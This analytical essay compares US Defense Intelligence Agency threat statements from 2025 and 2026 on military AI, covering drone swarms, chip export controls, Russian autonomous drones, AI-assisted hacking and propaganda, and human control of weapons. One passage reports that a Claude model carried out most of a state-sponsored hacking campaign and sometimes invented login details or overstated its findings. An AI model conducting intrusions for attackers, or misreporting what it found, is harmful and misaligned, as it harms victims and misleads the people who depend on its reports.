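In his section on the US homeland, Kruse warns about swarms, groups of drones that operate together. Swarms are hard to stop because defenders have a limited number of interceptors and can only deal with so many targets at once. AI could let the drones divide targets among themselves and adjust when some are shot down, without a separate pilot for each.

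Kruse wrote that more advanced drone swarms made the threat to traditional American defences more complicated, and that the drones' range, payload and power were all improving. He wrote that the problem would get worse as the technology matured and was combined with AI, big data, the Internet of Things and 5G networks. He did not report that anyone had flown an AI-controlled swarm over the United States.

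Kruse wrote that the threat from unmanned systems as a whole "probably will increase in coming years" because of commercial demand, better technology and the difficulty of working out what a drone's operator intends. In 2024 he had reported growing numbers of unidentified drones at training grounds and bases, and judged that adversaries were "probably" using them to spy.

Kruse reported outside experts' view that a quantum computer able to break encryption was "unlikely in this decade". In the passages on AI, he used no such words of probability and made no comparable forecast, so later readers have little to check.

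### China's drive and Russia's limits

Kruse wrote that China "continues its state-led drive to dominate critical advanced technology fields" and that the PLA was "striving to integrate" advanced technologies into its forces. He wrote that China also sponsored researchers who acquired intellectual property from Pentagon-funded projects, legally and illegally. Russia, he wrote, kept its "strategic ambition" to develop advanced military technology, but sanctions and export controls "are constraining its progress". The year before, he had predicted that they "will constrain" it.

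These sentences cover biotechnology, quantum science and microelectronics as well as AI. Kruse did not mention AI in his sections on China and Russia, although the China section covers missiles, satellites, cyber operations and the reorganisation of the PLA in detail. He also left out Berrier's term "intelligentized" warfare and Berrier's judgement that China was among the leaders in AI. The 2025 statement lists more military uses of AI than the 2021 one but has less on how good China is at AI.

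### Chips and export controls

Kruse called microelectronics the "linchpin of technology competition" and a "critical chokepoint". His argument starts with the enormous number of calculations needed to train a large AI model, which developers usually run on thousands of specialised chips at once. Older chips can do the same calculations, but a developer needs more of them, more electricity and more time. A country that cannot get advanced chips is therefore at a disadvantage in AI even if it has excellent programmers.

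The United States and its allies lead in designing and manufacturing these chips, so they can use export controls (legal limits on selling certain goods abroad) to deny China both the chips and the machines that make them. Kruse wrote that the controls "are slowing its efforts". The allies also screen foreign investments, which has made it harder for China to buy directly into microelectronics companies with military value.

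He then described how China was responding:

- It was spending heavily on its own supply chain and on making advanced chips at home.
- It was using "less efficient techniques with legacy equipment". This probably includes printing a fine pattern in several passes on an older machine, which takes longer and tends to produce more faulty chips.
- It had "exploited policy loopholes", of which he gave no examples.
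- It was investing in chip companies by indirect routes that hid its involvement. This was new in 2025.

Kruse did not estimate how many years the controls had set China back or how much of the gap China had closed, so his account fits both the view that the controls are working well and the view that China is getting around most of them. The controls may also have given China more reason to build its own industry. In the China section, he listed technological self-sufficiency by mid-century among Beijing's aims, and in 2024 he had warned that adversaries' efforts to rely less on foreign suppliers would limit America's chances to protect the technology.

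In 2025 Kruse wrote that Russia lagged "significantly behind" the leading producers and had to obtain chips for its armed forces indirectly and at greater expense, including through private companies in China. Russia was therefore using China to get around controls that also targeted China. Haines had told the Senate Armed Services Committee in 2024 that Chinese dual-use parts and materials had helped shift momentum in Ukraine towards Moscow.

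The argument is stronger for large AI models than for drones. Software that keeps a camera fixed on a vehicle can run on a cheap commercial processor, which is much harder to keep out of Russia than the many advanced chips needed for a data centre. Russia could therefore have the difficulties Kruse described and still use simple AI widely on the battlefield.

### Kruse's removal

The 2025 statement was Kruse's last. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed him and other senior officials that August (The Standard, *In latest purge Hegseth removes head of Pentagon intelligence agency*). News reports linked the dismissal to a preliminary DIA assessment, leaked in June, which found that American strikes had set Iran's nuclear programme back by only a few months. President Trump insisted that the strikes had obliterated it.

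*The World of Threats* (2025), a column in The Cipher Brief, had raised concerns about Kruse's position as early as May, for a different reason. It noted that Kruse had described the Islamic State as still very active, while Trump was boasting of having completely defeated its caliphate. The administration had also just fired two top National Intelligence Council officials over a report that contradicted Trump's view of Venezuelan gangs. Kruse's testimony on AI does not seem to have played any part in his dismissal, but the dismissal gave his successors a reason to be careful about publishing findings the president might dislike, on AI or anything else.

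## The 2026 statement, and how earlier judgements have held up

James Adams, a Marine Corps lieutenant general, became director on 20 February 2026, according to the Defense Intelligence Agency (2026). On 16 April, he testified to the House Armed Services subcommittee on intelligence and special operations. The War Department (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, published an hour-long video of the hearing.

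Much of the written statement is Kruse's text with small edits. Adams kept the opening list of seven technologies in the same order, with AI first. He renamed the technology section "Future Warfare and Advanced Technology Threats" and moved it to the end. The section includes a judgement that appears in none of the earlier statements, that AI "almost certainly will be the most influential technology for future warfare".

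| Subject | Kruse, 2025 | Adams, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's importance | One of four technologies threatening the US technological advantage | "Almost certainly" the most influential for future warfare |
| Military uses | Decision support, ISR and targeting, influence operations, cyber, more autonomous vehicles | Command and ISR, electronic warfare, autonomous robots and swarms, logistics, equipment design |
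| What armies need to use it well | Software, hardware and data suited to military systems | Nothing on this |
| Drones in Ukraine | "AI-enabled" drones "used widely", neither side named | Russian drones with "limited" AI for navigation and target detection |
| Robots | No forecast | AI for the physical world "probably" in military systems within 10 years |
| Russian hackers | No mention of AI | Adding language models to offensive operations |
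| North Korean hackers | No mention of AI | AI for phishing, fake CVs and disguised voices |
| Islamic State and al-Qaeda | Seeking AI to improve their weapons | No mention of AI |
| AI tools for biology | "Improve" adversaries' capabilities | Same claim |
| Chip controls on China | "Are slowing its efforts" | Same words |

Kruse had warned that a country needs suitable software, hardware and data to get much out of these technologies, and Ashley had made a related point about learning to fight with them. Adams wrote that AI could enhance "every aspect of military power" but did not mention what might stop an army from achieving that.

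### The next 20 years

Adams wrote that the character of warfare "will change significantly during the next 20 years", or by about 2046. He said war would "probably" become faster, with more AI-driven robots, more sensors, and closer links between sensors, weapons and decision-makers. The judgement about AI comes a little later in the statement and has no date, so the 20-year horizon applies to it only by inference from context.

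"Almost certainly" means a likelihood of 95 to 99 percent on the official scale, which is a lot of confidence for a judgement that will be very hard to check. In 2046 one historian could reasonably call AI the most influential technology and another could choose cheap drones, many of which carry little AI. The reason Adams gave, AI's "potential" to help everywhere, is also weaker than the judgement it supports, because a technology can help a little everywhere and still matter less than one that transforms a single part of war.

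The following week, Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific, gave the Senate Armed Services Committee a better argument. He said that drones and missiles have become commodities, so the advantage goes to whichever side can compute and decide better (Washington Times, 2026). But the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) observed in ODNI's Annual Threat Assessment of March 2026 that some armies had mass-produced cheap, simple weapons whose numbers made up for their lack of sophistication.

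The forecast about robots is easier to check. Adams wrote that in 2025 companies had improved the AI models and hardware that help robots operate in the physical world, and that military systems would "probably" incorporate these advances within 10 years. A conventional factory robot repeats movements that a programmer has specified, but a robot with one of the newer models can work out its own movements from camera images and an instruction such as "carry this box upstairs", even when something is in the way. This ability appeals to militaries because nobody can program a robot in advance for every obstacle it might meet, such as a pile of rubble.

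Adams did not name a country or say how many robots he expected. The forecast will be correct if one army fields a few such machines by 2036, so a likelihood of 55 to 80 percent seems cautious. He also did not say who was ahead, whereas Paparo told the senators that China had key advantages in robotics.

Both time horizons are long by the standards of the war in Ukraine, where the U.S. Intelligence Community says the two sides devise new measures and countermeasures within weeks.

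### AI in Russian drones

In 2025 Kruse wrote that sanctions and export controls were constraining Russia's progress in advanced technology. In 2026 Adams instead wrote that the war had slowed research on "some emerging technologies". He added that Russia was "transforming its military" with unmanned systems and using the conflict to "explore AI for military systems". In the technology section, he mentioned sanctions on Russia only in the passage on chips. Russia had also announced in 2025 a separate military branch for unmanned systems, which Adams expected to speed up training and spread lessons from the war in Ukraine.

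He was more precise than Kruse about the drones themselves, writing that since 2023 Russia had used drones with "limited AI-enabled capabilities for navigation and target detection". This is compatible with Kruse's claim that AI-enabled drones were in wide use, because simple software can be very common. Software that detects a target also doesn't necessarily choose it. It may draw a box around a truck on a screen and leave the operator to decide whether to attack.

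Evidence of something more advanced had already appeared in June 2025, when Ukraine's military intelligence service published details of the V2U, a Russian attack drone that it said could find and select targets by itself. The service said the drone's computer was Chinese and had a processor from the American company Nvidia. This suggests that export controls had not kept this class of chip out of Russian weapons.

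In a more serious case after the hearing, a small winged Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall on 6 July 2026, and the debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage from this and several other attacks and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian summary of a New York Times report. In an opinion article for The Moscow Times, *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, Dubow (2026) wrote that the drone had no connection to its operator.

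Russia's general weakness in AI, which Dubow also stressed, is no reason to doubt the report, because recognising a target takes far less computing power than running a large language model.

Later reports describe both Russia and Ukraine using AI in the war. Russia uses it to recognise targets and plan routes, and Ukraine's uses include automated gun turrets, according to Костенко (2026), in *Для розпізнавання цілей та планування маршруту дронів росіяни використовують штучний інтелект*, an article for the Ukrainian news site DSnews. President Zelensky warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027, Kakissis (2026) reported for NPR in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worried that battlefield incentives would end human targeting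 altogether.

Most of the evidence for Russian drones that choose their own targets comes from Ukraine, which has the wreckage but also an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. A few wrecks can show that Russia has such a drone, but not how many it flies. "Limited" was probably a fair description of the typical Russian drone in April 2026, but it seems to understate what the most advanced ones can do, if the Ukrainian account of the V2U is right.

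### China's standing and the chip controls

Unlike Kruse, Adams mentioned AI in his section on China, writing that China "seeks to dominate" AI along with biotechnology, quantum technology, semiconductors and energy. That is an ambition, though, and he repeated Kruse's phrase "striving to integrate" advanced technologies to describe what the PLA had achieved.

At the hearing, Adams warned that China was already integrating AI into "uncrewed systems, decision support, ISR and cyber ops", according to Lokmat Times' *China’s military rise alarms US intel chiefs* (2026), a wire-service report. His warning is the clearest public link a DIA director has made between the PLA and specific uses of AI, but it is not in his written statement. A year earlier, Kruse had attributed nearly the same list to "states" in general.

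Neither Adams nor Kruse ranked China in AI, but the U.S. Intelligence Community called China "the most capable competitor" and judged that it aims to displace the United States as the global leader by 2030. It cited China's data, large talent pool, government funding and growing partnerships abroad. Paparo said the United States was ahead in AI agents, large models and computing power, but that its lead was "tenuous" and amounted to "six months to 12 months at the most".

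The passage on chips hardly changed. Adams repeated that export controls on China "are slowing its efforts" and that China was responding by using older equipment and policy loopholes. He also repeated that China was disguising its investments in chip companies because the United States and its allies screen direct ones. He added that in 2025 Beijing had pledged "extraordinary measures" to make its supply chains independent. Elsewhere he said China had imposed export restrictions of its own on critical minerals and rare earths, although some were on pause, and had opened lawsuits and security investigations against American chip companies.

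The "efforts" in that sentence are China's attempts to secure its chip supply and make advanced chips at home. Neither director estimated how far the controls had set back Chinese AI, which would also depend on how much a shortage of chips holds back the training and use of models.

At the end of 2026 the strongest public AI models are still American and the best Chinese ones are some months behind, much as Paparo said in April. Chinese developers have complained about the export controls. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. But Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, called the controls "a failure" in May 2025 and argued that they had spurred China to develop its own chips faster. Both men had an interest, since the controls stop Nvidia from selling some of its best products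 in a very large market, and Liang wanted the chips.

Both could be right, because the controls may hurt Chinese AI developers now and help Chinese chipmakers later. The size of the gap does not settle the question either, because nobody knows how good Chinese models would be without the controls. China might have caught up, or American companies might have led anyway because they started early and spent heavily. The gap does show that the controls have not kept China from building models close to the best, and many military tasks do not need the best model.

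A chip shortage might also limit how many copies of a model China can run at once, which would matter if its army wanted AI in every headquarters. However, the U.S. Intelligence Community wrote that China was "driving AI adoption at scale", so any limit had not prevented wide adoption.

### Generative AI in hacking and propaganda

Adams wrote that Russian hackers were incorporating large language models and other generative AI into their offensive operations. He judged that this "probably will improve" Russia's ability to automate attacks on American networks. In 2021 Berrier had forecast that Russia and China would use AI to develop autonomous cyber weapons. Adams's claim partly supports that forecast for Russia, but using a model to write code or sort stolen files still falls far short of developing a weapon that acts without an operator.

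Adams gave more concrete examples from North Korea, whose hackers were using AI to automate phishing (messages that trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful files), create fake CVs and change their voices in job interviews. North Koreans hired under false names can send their wages home and gain access to their employers' networks. Adams listed IT work for foreign companies among the ways the country pays for imports for its weapons programmes.

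The written section on Chinese hackers does not mention AI, which is odd given the best-documented case of alleged Chinese hacking with AI. In November 2025 the American AI company Anthropic reported that a group had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations. It judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of decisions, and that only a small number of the attacks had succeeded. The model sometimes invented login details or overstated what it had found. Some security researchers objected that the company had published too little technical detail for others to check its account.

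Evidence about states is easily confused with evidence about criminals. At a Senate hearing in March 2026, Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, cited an August 2025 extortion campaign against governments, hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) attributed the operation to China. The details closely match a case with at least 17 victims that Anthropic published that August, but Anthropic attributed it to a cybercriminal and did not mention any government involvement.

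On propaganda, Adams wrote only that state and nonstate actors had used generative AI in influence operations. ODNI said even less. Defense One noted that neither ODNI's new report nor the March hearing had any meaningful discussion of AI in disinformation or election interference, although officials had discussed both at length in 2024. It linked the omission to the Trump administration's dismantling of government work against misinformation. A change in policy seems a likelier explanation than a change in the threat, since Kaja Kallas, the European Union's foreign policy chief, said the same week that AI had taken "cognitive warfare to the next level".

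How well such propaganda works is much less certain than whether states produce it. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert campaigns in three months, from Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli company. It rated none of them above 2 on an impact scale of 1 to 6. But the campaigns predate much of the recent progress in realistic video, and OpenAI could study only users of its own products. Defense One was more pessimistic, writing that AI-made falsehoods had spread across social media worldwide, often with the support of China and Russia.

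### Accidents and human control

The U.S. Intelligence Community wrote that armies had already used AI in recent conflicts "to influence targeting and streamline decisionmaking", and called this a significant shift in modern warfare, but did not name the armies. The United States has been equipping its own forces with AI tools. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told another House subcommittee in May that his office was supplying them to special operations forces and the major military commands. Adams's only specific example of AI in combat was Russia's drones.

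The reports differ more on safety. The U.S. Intelligence Community called it "essential" that people keep control of the machines and of how AI is used. It also wrote that AI autonomy poses risks in military and intelligence applications, and that engineers need to reduce these risks before anyone deploys the systems broadly. ODNI had also warned in 2019 of unexpected outcomes from reliance on AI.

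Adams's statement contains no such warning. It does not discuss accidents with military AI, unintended escalation caused by an AI system, or the loss of human control over one. Kruse's 2025 passages on AI and Ashley's single sentence on it in 2018 do not discuss these dangers either.

One possible, though partial, explanation is that the statement's task is to describe foreign threats. ODNI's advice about careful engineering seems to be aimed at least partly at America's own systems, which are outside DIA's subject. But a foreign army's accident can also threaten Americans, and Adams did cover other kinds of accidents. He wrote that the risk of laboratory accidents "may be increasing" around the world, and that China's aggressive manoeuvres in the South China Sea could lead to escalation. A Chinese drone that mistook a Philippine patrol boat for an attacker would belong in the same section.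 DIA may have had too little evidence of such failures to report them, or may have kept the evidence classified.

The Zaporizhzhia strike came too late to be included in the April statement, but it may be an example. If the Ukrainian investigators are right, software chose the target, and the drone hit a wall on its way there and killed three people.
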